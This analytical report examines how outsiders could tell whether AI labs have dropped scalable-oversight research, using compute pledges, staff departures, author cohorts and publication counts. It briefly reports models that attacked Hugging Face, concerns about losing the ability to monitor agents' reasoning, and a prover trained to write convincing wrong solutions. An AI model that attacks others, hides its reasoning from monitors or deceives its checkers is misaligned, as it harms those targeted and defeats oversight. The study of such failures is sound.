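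OpenAI could still keep the promise by giving the compute to the same research in other teams before July 2027. But outsiders could not check this unless the company disclosed how much compute it had provided and which projects it had counted. The pledge was also for 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If its total compute has tripled since then, the pledged amount is less than 7% of the new total. So even if outsiders learned that alignment research receives 7% of the company's compute today, they could not tell whether OpenAI was keeping its promise without knowing how much the total had grown.

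Kahn also reports that OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and that researchers who needed more between budgets could apply for "flex" compute. Managers routinely rejected Superalignment's applications. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. If research executives already control the compute of a separate team like Superalignment, the team could lose little by moving into research.

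The official leadership of Superalignment was misleading too. Ilya Sutskever co-led the team and remained at OpenAI until May 2024, so to outsiders the chief scientist appeared to be in charge. Kahn's sources said he had no access to the team's work and no role in directing it after Thanksgiving 2023, following his part in the board's brief removal of Sam Altman. They also said he was the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Five sources thought the compute shortages worsened after the board crisis, while another said the team had faced them from the beginning.

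OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions about the pledge. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, had already replied to Jan Leike's public complaint that his team was short of compute. They wrote that OpenAI needed to keep improving its safety work as its models became more capable, and stressed rigorous testing and close feedback. Kahn interpreted this as a shift from theoretical work on controlling future models towards testing models under development. If he was right, the reply is evidence of drift, because scalable oversight is meant to keep working as models become more capable than their supervisors. Altman and Brockman gave no figure for the compute that Superalignment received.

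### Later reports about resources

Criddle (February 2026) reported in *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental research to the language models behind ChatGPT. Her sources were ten current and former employees. Researchers had to apply to top executives for computing credits, and people close to the company said that those who did not work on language models often received none or too few to test their ideas. The shift had apparently been under way for months, and in December 2025 Altman had declared a "code red" over the need to improve ChatGPT.

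Chen rejected this description. He said that long-term, foundational research still received most of OpenAI's compute and investment and included hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves. Both accounts could be correct. If long-term research's share of compute fell from 80% to 60%, for example, it would still receive most of the compute, but many of its researchers would be short of chips. Whether the accounts conflict also depends on what Chen counts as long-term research. He might include early work on the next large language model, which the employees might regard as work for ChatGPT.

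Criddle's report is weak evidence about scalable oversight in particular. Her clearest examples are the image and video teams and a researcher who wanted models to keep learning after training. Research on debate or AI critics uses language models, so it might have escaped the cuts or even benefited from them. But much of it is long-term research with no immediate use in ChatGPT, the kind of work her sources said was losing out. It would help to know how much compute OpenAI gave this research before and after the code red.

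By August 2026 Altman was describing a shift in the other direction. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Altman then told the journalist Alex Heath that the company had moved a lot of compute to alignment research and to new systems for monitoring its models, according to the newsletter thezvi. He gave no amounts in the quoted remarks. An increase after a public failure may also be temporary, so alignment's share of compute a year later would be more informative than its share in August.

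Even an exact figure for alignment compute would need careful interpretation, because practical work on current models could account for all of an increase. Some scalable-oversight research also needs little compute. A study of whether people judge answers better with an AI assistant may instead take hundreds of hours of human work. A lab that moved from training experiments to such studies would use less compute without necessarily putting in less effort.

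### Integration at other labs and its costs

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan describes its research on amplified oversight, but a research plan is not evidence of who controls the chips or who can delay a model. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* reports that Demis Hassabis has since moved from chief executive to chair of Google DeepMind and become chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. This could change the reporting lines of everyone below him without changing anyone's research. At Anthropic, too, an alignment team's place on the org chart would show little unless outsiders also knew who set its budget and who could overrule its leader.

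Integration can put more people on safety work. At OpenAI, practical alignment grew after it spread to other teams, while Superalignment stayed small. Glaese may also be better placed to defend the research than Leike was, because she has authority over both safety and research staff. She might be able to give a safety project people or compute that a separate team would have to request from another executive.

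That authority also makes much depend on one person's priorities. A product team will quickly notice if nobody works on guardrails, because the next launch needs them, but it will not notice if nobody works on supervising systems that do not exist yet. When Glaese or a successor must choose between the two just before a release, the guardrails will usually seem more urgent. Integration therefore probably helps practical alignment more than it helps scalable oversight, and a manager who opposes the choice may have no separate route to the chief executive.

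The two-week pause shows that OpenAI could interrupt its training after merging safety with research, which is some evidence against the view that a merged organization will never slow down. But the company acted after its models had attacked another business, so the pause does not settle the argument. A harder test would be whether the company paused when safety staff asked for a delay before anything had gone wrong.

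## Departures: who left, where they went and what they worked on next

Researchers often announce their own departures, so outsiders usually learn who has left a lab long before they learn how it divides its compute. A departure also reduces the work on an agenda, at least until someone takes over. But lists of departures omit the people who joined in the same months and rarely show what those who left worked on next.

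### Why departures are a biased indicator

The press covers exits far more than hires. In July 2026, Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* put Johannes Heidecke's exit in the headline and mentioned only in the last paragraph that OpenAI had hired a head of preparedness earlier that year. A lab can also grow quickly while the news is about people leaving. According to *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenAI had 770 employees around the time its board fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and 1,700 about a year later. A company hiring at that rate could replace a dozen safety researchers without outsiders noticing, although nearly all the new hires may have worked on products.

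People also treat a well-known member's departure as if the whole team had left. Ilya Sutskever's resignation in May 2024 was front-page news, but by Kahn's account he had not helped direct Superalignment for about six months, so the team lost little of his work when he resigned. That month, Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that only three of ten contributors to a December 2023 post announcing Superalignment's grants for outside researchers still worked at OpenAI. The seven departures don't amount to 70% of a research team, because the contributors included the company's head of social impact and its head of nonprofit and strategic initiatives.

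A researcher who leaves a lab may also continue its agenda at another, as Geoffrey Irving did when he moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and kept working on debate. A list of OpenAI's departures would not show that this work continued at DeepMind.

### Fortune's estimate

The best-known figure for OpenAI's losses comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit the company in April 2024. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, a Fortune article published that August (Goldman, 2024), he said that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety, which aims to keep future artificial general intelligence from causing a catastrophe, and that only about 16 remained. That is a 47% drop, described in the headline as "nearly half".

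Kokotajlo seems to have relied on personal knowledge. The article contains no list of the 30 people and no criteria for including them. He had been gone for four months, so he probably heard about the latest exits from friends who still worked there. If each of his two numbers is off by two people, the share that left could range from 36% to 56%.

Goldman names ten of the leavers: Sutskever, Jan Leike, John Schulman, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda and Todor Markov. Transformer's May count included six others: William Saunders, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Pavel Izmailov, Ryan Lowe, Cullen O'Keefe and Kokotajlo. That makes 16 names, two more than the 14 that Kokotajlo's figures imply. Dropping O'Keefe and Kokotajlo, who worked on policy and governance, would remove the difference, but that may be a coincidence.

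An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems", believed in its scientific approach to risk, and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial. In the statements Fortune quotes, the company did not dispute Kokotajlo's numbers or give its own. Two months later, the forum post about Brundage's resignation repeated the estimate as "more than half".

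Even if the estimate were exact, it would not measure the remaining effort. Kokotajlo said that some of the people who stayed had moved to teams that let them work on similar projects, but that doesn't establish what the others were doing. New recruits could also have replaced the people who left. OpenAI grew by about 930 people in the year after the board crisis, and if 14 of them, or 1.5%, had gone into AGI safety, the group would have been back to 30. The group also covered more than scalable oversight, so that agenda could have lost more or fewer than half its researchers.

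Some readers drew stronger conclusions from less evidence. In *The number of safety focussed researchers employed by OpenAI is dropping rapidly*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant objected that the links showed only two recent departures, in very different circumstances. Another counted up to five, depending on the definition of a safety researcher. A participant then cut their estimate of OpenAI's core safety work by "probably over 50%", citing the departures and the news that Superalignment had never received its promised compute. Five departures would be 17% of Kokotajlo's figure of 30, so most of that cut must rest on the missing compute.

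### What leavers say about their reasons

Leike gave the most detailed public explanation for leaving. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes his posts of May 17, 2024, in which he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, until they "reached a breaking point". He also wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." Digi24's *OpenAI dizolvă echipa concentrată pe riscurile pe termen lung ale AI*, a Romanian report based on CNBC's coverage, adds that Leike had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place in the world to do this research. He wanted the company to put more of its effort into security, monitoring, preparedness, safety and effects on society. He also said that his team was short of compute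 and that its research was getting harder and harder to do.

Leike's claim that his team was short of compute is good evidence of drift. Whether OpenAI had the wrong priorities is partly a matter of opinion, but the shortage is a factual claim that Kahn's sources supported, and renaming a team could not have caused it. Leike did have some interest in making OpenAI look bad, since he joined a competitor within two weeks. If the shortage dated from the team's first days, as one of Kahn's sources said, OpenAI never gave the agenda the resources it had announced, and its support for the agenda declined less than the announcement would suggest.

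Schulman, who took over Leike's role, gave a very different account when he left in August. He wrote that he wanted to focus more on alignment and return to hands-on technical work (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup*). He added that lack of support for alignment research was not why he was leaving, and that OpenAI's leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area". Both accounts may be accurate. Conditions could have improved after May, or Schulman could have meant all the company's alignment work, including the well-staffed practical side, while Leike meant Superalignment.

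Friendly farewells are also easy to give, and people who criticized OpenAI on leaving could lose a lot of money. According to *OpenAI Exodus*, a May 2024 account of the resignations, Kokotajlo gave up equity worth 85% of his family's net worth rather than sign an agreement never to disparage the company. Saunders, asked why he had quit, answered "no comment". An analyst should therefore give little weight to silence or praise from people who left OpenAI in this period.

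Some people on these lists did not choose to leave. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* relays a report that OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Kokotajlo's impression that people were "individually giving up" cannot explain those two departures, although the agenda loses a researcher's work whatever the reason for leaving.

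### The 2026 exits

Axios lists together four people with safety or ethics roles who left OpenAI in the summer of 2026, though their jobs had little in common. They were Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist; Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led AI safety teams; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics.

Heidecke's exit matters most for alignment research because he was responsible for model alignment, along with much of the testing of current models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reports that he joined as a safety analyst in 2021 and took over the post in 2024, when Lilian Weng left to co-found a startup. OpenAI filled the post both times, though only on an interim basis after Heidecke. Agarwal's exit may matter too, but "AI safety teams" is too vague to show whether she managed alignment research, and Axios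 describes that role as a past one. Achiam's old team promoted the company's mission and Bakalar worked on ethics, so neither exit should change an estimate of technical alignment work.

OpenAI was losing executives as well as safety staff. Its chief revenue officer, its former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy all left within about a month, as the company prepared to go public. To show that safety in particular was losing people, an analyst would have to compare its departure rate with that of the rest of the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* treats the exits as a worrying series but concedes that it would be unfair to assume a common cause without evidence connecting them.

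OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Balesni, Korbak and Jasmine Wang, in autumn 2026. The Associated Press reported in October that Balesni had been working across companies on commitments to keep advanced models possible to monitor (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). According to The Indian Express, Korbak had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning (*OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). All three had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

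OpenAI and the three researchers it fired disagree about the reason. Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, the outside organization that investigated the attack, but that he believed the real reason was his warnings. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full a statement in which OpenAI's research leaders said that all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* describes a letter in which the researchers maintained that they had acted within the company's working norms.

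Outsiders can't settle that dispute, but they can ask how much effort OpenAI still puts into monitorability, meaning how well an overseer can detect a model's misbehaviour from its reasoning and actions. OpenAI said it still invests "significant resources" in this. The company could lose three researchers on the subject and keep a large program, so it would be more informative to know who took over their projects.

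### Tracing the authors of a paper

Press lists begin with the people who left, so they cannot show what share of a group stayed. An author cohort avoids this problem because it begins with everyone who wrote a particular paper. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a paper on the agenda from around the time of the reorganization, before looking up what happened to its authors.
2. List the authors, and decide whether to include people the lab credits only as contributors.
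3. Fix the later dates at which to check on them, using the same dates for everyone.
4. Record each person's employer and research topic at each date, using papers, staff profiles or news reports from around that time. Where there is no good evidence, write "not established".
5. Count departures from the lab separately from departures from the topic, and give a range that allows for the missing cases.

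The prover-verifier paper by Kirchner and colleagues has six authors and came from a group called the Superalignment Games team. According to a footnote in its August 2024 version, Leike, Burda and Harri Edwards did the work "while at OpenAI", which implies that they had since left. Fortune also lists Kirchner among those who left.

| Author | At OpenAI at the end of August 2024? | Topic in 2026 |
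|---|---|---|
| Jan Hendrik Kirchner | No | Weak-to-strong supervision, at Anthropic |
| Yining Chen | No sign of having left | Not established |
| Harri Edwards | No | Not established |
| Jan Leike | No | Weak-to-strong supervision, at Anthropic |
| Nat McAleese | No sign of having left | Not established |
| Yuri Burda | No | Not established |

OpenAI had therefore lost at least four of the six authors, or 67%, within about three months of closing Superalignment. Using the footnote alone would have given a count of three, and neither press list included Edwards. Each person in a cohort of six changes the result by 17 percentage points, so the figure is a poor estimate for the whole agenda.

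At least two of the four people who left kept working on the same problem, though not necessarily on the same line of research. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), whose five authors include Kirchner and Leike, studies weak-to-strong generalization, which is a different method from a prover-verifier game.

The December 2023 weak-to-strong paper by Burns and colleagues gives a larger cohort of twelve authors. The later dates for this cohort are March 2025, when OpenAI published a paper on chain-of-thought monitoring, and April 2026, when Anthropic announced the work by Wen and colleagues.

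| Outcome | Authors | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Left OpenAI, on the same topic at Anthropic in 2026 | Kirchner, Leike | 2 |
| Changed topic inside OpenAI, then left | Izmailov | 1 |
| Left OpenAI, later topic not established | Aschenbrenner, Burns, Sutskever, Wu | 4 |
| At OpenAI in March 2025, on chain-of-thought monitoring | Bowen Baker, Leo Gao | 2 |
| Neither employer nor topic established | Chen, Adrien Ecoffet, Manas Joglekar | 3 |

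Seven of the twelve had left OpenAI by March 2025. Three cases are missing, so the share who left was between 58% and 83%. The blog post by Burns and colleagues about the paper lists only eight people as authors and credits others as contributors. Six of those eight had left, which is 75% with no missing cases. These figures are all higher than Kokotajlo's 47%, perhaps because Superalignment lost a larger share of its people than the rest of AGI safety did.

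Izmailov's case shows why employer and topic need separate columns. OpenAI's *Virtual Event*, the page for a talk on the paper, lists him among the speakers as a Superalignment researcher, but his biography on the same page says he was working on reasoning and had previously been on Superalignment. He had stopped working on the agenda before OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, so using the dismissal date would put his departure from the agenda too late.

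Baker and Gao stayed at OpenAI but changed what they worked on. Both co-wrote *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues), which tests whether a weaker model can catch a stronger one misbehaving by reading its reasoning. Baker also worked on a later paper, *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues). If chain-of-thought monitoring counts as scalable oversight, OpenAI kept at least two of the twelve on the agenda; otherwise, none of them can be shown to have stayed on it there.

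Matching authors by surname often causes errors in this kind of work. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, reports research done in Anthropic's fellowship program in 2026. Its first author is Chen Yueh-Han, but a careless search would have wrongly placed Yining Chen, an untraced OpenAI author, at Anthropic. Kirchner's name on the paper confirms that he was still doing alignment research.

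### A lab's loss and the field's loss

When Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024, he announced that he would "continue the superalignment mission" with a team working on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research. Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, thought the job sounded almost identical to Leike's old one. His move from OpenAI to Anthropic did not change the number of people in the field working on the problem. Leike's 2026 paper with Kirchner confirms that he acted on the announcement.

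Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presents the weak-to-strong work as scalable oversight, whereas OpenAI's 2023 paper had contrasted the two. Most of this work should still be counted separately from scalable oversight, but one of the methods that Wen and colleagues tried for comparison would pass the test for scalable oversight because it trains the strong model to write critiques that help its weaker teacher.

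Schulman's move is harder to classify. He joined Anthropic to work on alignment but left after five months for a startup founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Goldman could not establish why he left or what he would do there. A count in December 2024 would have recorded a transfer between labs, but by March 2025 his topic would have been listed as "not established", and he may have left alignment research.

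A transfer between labs can make the world less safe even if the field loses nobody. Supervision methods have to work on the models a lab trains, and researchers at Anthropic cannot test their methods on OpenAI's unreleased systems. OpenAI can read what they publish, but it needs its own people who understand the methods well enough to use them. It therefore matters whether 30 researchers are split evenly between two labs or all work at one.

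Cohorts also leave out replacements, because nobody can join the author list of an old paper. Tracing backwards from a newer paper partly fixes this. Seven of the nine people who wrote OpenAI's March 2025 monitoring paper had not worked on the weak-to-strong paper, nor had eleven of the twelve who wrote *Monitoring Monitorability*. OpenAI clearly found other people for this research, although some of them, such as its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, had been at the company for years and may have spent little time on the papers.

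Headcounts may become a less useful sign of whether a lab has abandoned an agenda, because AI agents can now do some of the research. Two researchers on Anthropic's weak-to-strong project spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between the weak teacher and a strong model trained on correct labels. Nine AI agents then recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best ideas on a production model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise, so the agents were not yet a full substitute for researchers. But a lab that uses them could lose several people from an agenda and still run more experiments on it than before.

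## Publication counts: delay, secrecy, venue and search terms

A count of papers can change even when researchers do the same amount of work, because a project has to pass several steps before it is counted, and each step can change. The count still seems a more direct sign of effort than a team's name or a list of departures, because papers record actual research. Outsiders can also repeat the count from public sources.

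### From a finished project to a count

Researchers finish a project, the lab clears it for release, and the authors publish it at a conference, on a preprint server or on the company's website. A database then has to index it, and the analyst's search terms have to match it. If every project would yield one paper, then:

count = projects finished × share released × share indexed × share matched + false matches

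The three shares multiplied together give the visibility of the work. False matches are unrelated papers that the search picks up.

Suppose a lab finishes 20 scalable-oversight projects every year. A database indexes three quarters of what the lab releases, and the analyst's search terms match two thirds of the indexed papers, with no false matches. Over three years, only the lab's release rules change.

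| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects finished | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Share released | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Papers released | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| Papers indexed | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| Papers matched (the count) | 8 | 6 | 4 |

The count halves in two years although the lab finishes 20 projects every year. A second lab that kept releasing 80% of its work but cut its projects from 20 to 15 and then to 10 would produce the same counts, so an analyst who has only the bottom row cannot tell the two labs apart.

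### Delay

Even a lab that releases everything publishes its papers some time after the work. The prover-verifier paper, for example, came out in July 2024, two months after OpenAI closed the team behind it. When Brundage announced the end of AGI Readiness that October, he wrote that his team had recently been working on a framework for describing levels of AI, and that he hoped he and OpenAI could soon publish a related paper. A chart of papers by publication date would count such a paper as new output, so it can make a closed team look active for months and date the end of its work too late.

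A change in the length of the delay causes a different error. Suppose a lab has been publishing 20 papers a year, spread evenly and each as soon as it is ready, and then imposes a six-month embargo on new papers. It publishes nothing for six months, so its total is 10 in the first year and 20 again in the second. This looks like a collapse followed by a recovery, even though the lab has been producing research at the same rate throughout. If the lab were permanently withholding some papers, the count would stay down, so an analyst who suspects an embargo should wait for it to run out before concluding that research has declined.

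### Release rules at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing, according to more of the report reproduced in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One current researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now", referring to the Google research behind today's language models.

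Berkowitz reports in *Shifting Tides* that DeepMind replied that researchers learn early on under the rules what they can publish, and that the lab still publishes hundreds of papers a year. This reply is compatible with the scientists' account, because a lab can publish hundreds of papers and still hold back most of those on one subject.

It is unclear how often safety research counted as strategic, but there is some reason to think the rules affected it. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* cites researchers who say the lab held back work that showed Google's models performing worse and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Safety papers often describe how a model fails, and a study in which a Gemini model fools its human judges would embarrass Google even though it would be useful to the field.

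Brundage wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and that people reviewed its output from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on every topic he cared about. He thought some publication limits were reasonable in industry and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy on them. His complaint is good evidence that review kept some policy research from the public, but weaker evidence about scalable oversight. He believed that policy research, more often than safety and security work, was better done outside a company. A paper on models that critique AI output is also less likely than one on regulation to conflict with the company's political positions.

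Labs also have more reason to withhold some kinds of safety research than others. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, the 2024 count by Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists several reasons a lab might not publish safety results. Some results make models more capable as well as safer, so publishing them helps competitors, and some have implications for national security. Sometimes nobody wants to write the paper. The three researchers consider interpretability, the study of models' internal mechanisms, relatively unproblematic to publish, while some work on resisting attacks is safer unpublished because it would help attackers. If a lab tightens its publication rules, its papers may therefore shift towards interpretability even if the mix of its research stays the same. A lab could also publish less on scalable oversight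 for commercial reasons. A method that helps people judge answers better also gives the company better training data, so papers on it might stop appearing just when it begins to work.

Release rules may also reduce the research itself. Fortune (2026) reports figures from Zeki, a firm that tracks where technical staff work, showing that DeepMind now adds about two researchers and advanced engineers for every one who leaves, down from roughly 12. The change coincided with the tighter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions for people who want to do research. The timing doesn't prove this, since competitors may have paid more. The lab was also still growing at two arrivals per departure. But if Zeki is right, the rules hide existing work and also slow research hiring, so an analyst could not correct DeepMind's publication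 count by adjusting for secrecy alone.

### Blogs, conferences and vocabulary

A lab can drop out of a publication count by releasing its research in a different place. OpenAI runs an Alignment Research Blog, which it describes as informal updates from its team. One post presents LASER, a method for finding the conversations most worth examining when evaluating a model's safety. A count of conference papers would leave out this post, as would a count based on a database that excludes company websites. If OpenAI's researchers wrote up more of their smaller results on the blog, their total output might rise while their paper count fell.

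Companies in general have become less visible at conferences. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) finds that the share of papers at five AI conferences with at least one industry author has declined notably since a peak between 2018 and 2021. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that the share of papers with industry funding declined after 2020. It warns that this need not mean companies are doing less research, and suggests that they are moving to cheaper and faster outlets. A fall in one lab's oversight papers at these conferences is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it with the lab's papers on other subjects. If those fell by the same proportion, a change of venue is a better explanation than a loss of interest in oversight.

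Keyword searches can miss relevant papers when labs use different vocabulary, as Google DeepMind does with "amplified oversight", or when a title has none of the usual words, as with the prover-verifier paper, whose title doesn't contain "oversight", "alignment" or "safety". *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a study of 424 web articles and 180 publications by OpenAI, shows how the company's vocabulary has changed. In the publications, "policy" was most prominent from 2017 to 2019, "safety" and "risk" peaked in 2019 and 2023, and "alignment" became a technical focus only more recently. The web articles tend to group many different concerns under "AI safety". A search for "alignment" would therefore show growth at OpenAI partly because its authors had adopted the word, and a search for "safety" would give different results on the website and in the papers. Double coding would show how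 much of such a change came from the labels.

### Studies that count safety papers by company

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* covers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind from January 2022 to July 2024. Delaney, Guest and Williams looked for papers on the companies' websites and on a preprint server. On the server, they searched titles for safety terms and considered only papers whose first author listed one of the three companies as an affiliation. They then read titles and abstracts, and sometimes whole papers, to decide what to include. They assigned each of the 80 included papers to one category. "Enhancing human feedback" was the largest with 31 papers, or 39%, followed by mechanistic interpretability with 19 and robustness with 10. They found no papers on controlling untrusted AIs.

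An earlier version of the study counted 61 papers. The team then found that errors in its code had excluded relevant papers, and the corrected total was 80. This 31% increase involved no change in the labs' activity, yet it is larger than many of the year-to-year changes that an outsider might want to explain.

Delaney, Guest and Williams classified papers by content, so a new name for an old method would not have misled them once a paper was in their sample. But a paper with the new name in its title might not have entered the sample unless the company's website linked to it. The study still cannot be used to distinguish relabelling from decline at OpenAI. Its headline results pool all 31 months, which end only two and a half months after Superalignment closed. Its category "Enhancing human feedback" is also much broader than scalable oversight, since it covers ordinary RLHF as well as debate.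 A lab could have moved everyone from debate to ordinary RLHF without changing its total. Delaney, Guest and Williams say that leaving out unpublished research, and research that companies share in forms other than papers, is a potentially significant limitation.

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written by people at five companies and six American universities. They classed 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research, 383 of them from the companies. Most of the data came from OpenAlex, an open database of research papers, which had no papers from Anthropic and left out papers that companies had published only on their own websites. To make up for this, they collected papers and posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's sites, but they did not do the same for Google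 DeepMind. A DeepMind result that appeared only on its website would therefore be missing, even though a similar OpenAI post would be counted.

Their data suggest that published generative AI research fell generally between 2023 and 2024, and especially steeply at Google DeepMind. They offer two explanations: that DeepMind was holding papers back for competitive reasons, and that it had shifted from pure research to developing the Gemini product. Secrecy would make DeepMind's research less visible, while a move towards products would reduce the research effort, and the count cannot separate the two. Output also fell at Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington. Three of these are universities with no product like Gemini to protect, so some of the fall may come from the database or the search terms. The count covers generative AI papers of every kind, so it does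 not show that safety research fell.

The study is of little help for scalable oversight because none of its eight safety categories is for oversight, and its alignment category includes work to make models functional and helpful. A language model assigned the categories from titles and abstracts, so a change in terminology would matter less than in a keyword search. But the paper gives three different names for that model, which makes the classification hard to repeat.

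*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* and the study by Strauss and colleagues both stop before the summer of 2025. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) extends to the end of that year, using 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publication list. A language model judged from each title whether the work was about safety. The author then estimated that safety's share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic.

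Safety work can become a smaller share of a lab's publications even as the lab publishes more of it. If Anthropic had published 20 safety posts out of 25 in one year and 30 out of 60 in a later one, its safety share would have dropped from 80% to 50% while its safety output grew by half. The author notes that Anthropic's safety research may have held steady while the people building its products became more vocal. The author also says the biggest fault of the analysis is that it treats every item as equal, even when one company's item is a blog post and another's is a paper. With so few posts and only their titles, the study could detect a large change in what a lab chooses to present, but not whether the lab had renamed or dropped a particular agenda.

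The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most recent of these efforts, with evidence up to June 3, 2026. One of its 37 indicators tracks whether companies publish research relevant to extreme risks, and lists scalable oversight as an example. The papers come from AI Lab Watch, a tracker last updated in September 2025, and the institute added later ones itself. If the institute was stricter or looser than the tracker about what to include, the number of papers would shift after September 2025 even if companies published at the same rate.

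The index reports grades, not trends. The research indicator is one of four in the existential safety category, in which Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+ and Google DeepMind a D. The expert reviewers could weigh the indicators as they liked, so a lower grade might reflect a weaker plan for controlling future systems and have nothing to do with papers. The institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, which makes it difficult to distinguish poor transparency from poor strategy and implementation.

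### Counts that come out too high

A publication count can also hide a decline. Suppose a lab cuts its oversight projects from six a year to three, but its researchers go from writing one paper per project to writing two, one on the method and one on a trial with human judges. The lab still publishes six papers a year.

One project can also appear under two titles. Strauss and colleagues found that their data seemed to lack OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions, which had 13,000 citations. They had only an earlier version with a different title. If the data had included both versions, removing duplicates by title would not have caught the pair, and OpenAI would have got credit for two papers.

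The number of papers credited to a lab depends on how work with outside partners is counted. If a university student leads a paper with ten authors, one of them from an AI lab, a rule that counts any paper with a lab author gives the lab one paper. Strauss and colleagues divide credit by authorship, which gives the lab a tenth of a paper. Delaney, Guest and Williams would give it nothing unless the lab's website linked to the paper. Dividing credit reduced the companies' total from 383 safety papers to 255. But it can also make a lab's effort appear to fall when it hasn't. If four lab researchers who used to publish only with each other start working with four academics, their credit for each paper drops by half even if they work as hard as before.

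Interns and visiting fellows are harder to classify, because the lab may provide the compute and supervision while someone on a temporary contract does most of the work. A lab that replaced its permanent oversight staff with fellows could keep publishing at the same rate for some time, but it would have fewer people who could apply the methods to its next model. The Future of Life Institute lists support for outside researchers, including mentorships, as a separate indicator from a company's own research. But its reviewers give one grade for the whole existential-safety category, so strong support for outside researchers can offset a decline in the company's own work.

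Papers about ordinary product work also use safety terms. Strauss and colleagues began with a list that included "evaluation", "testing", "security" and "trust", and roughly half of their generative AI papers contained at least one term on it. A language model then screened those papers and rejected about two thirds of them, so a keyword count alone would have been about three times as high. As companies test more products and describe the results in safety terms, false matches can increase enough to hide a real decline in oversight research.

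## Prover-verifier games and AI critics: from a Superalignment paper to a code reviewer

OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in May 2024, but two of the team's papers appeared afterward, one in June on an AI critic called CriticGPT and one in July on prover-verifier games. In both projects, researchers tried to make a strong model's work easier for a weaker judge to check. One of CriticGPT's developers later helped build a code reviewer that OpenAI uses every day. The best-known candidate for a successor to the prover-verifier work at OpenAI is a "universal verifier" described in press reports, but its connection to the 2024 paper is unproven.

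### How a prover-verifier game works

A model can reach the right answer through a solution that nobody can follow. Kirchner and colleagues wanted legible solutions, meaning ones clear enough that a person or a trusted system would notice any errors. They used a small language model as a stand-in for the human reader, partly because this scales more easily than relying on people alone.

In their game, a large model called the prover writes solutions to math problems, and a small model called the verifier scores how likely each solution is to be correct. The prover has two roles. When its prompt tells it to be helpful, training rewards it for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. When its prompt tells it to be sneaky, training rewards it for solutions that are wrong but still convince the verifier. Training proceeds in rounds:

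1. The prover writes many solutions to problems with known answers, and some of them contain natural mistakes.
2. The verifier learns from these solutions to predict which ones are correct.
3. The prover practises both roles against this verifier through reinforcement learning.
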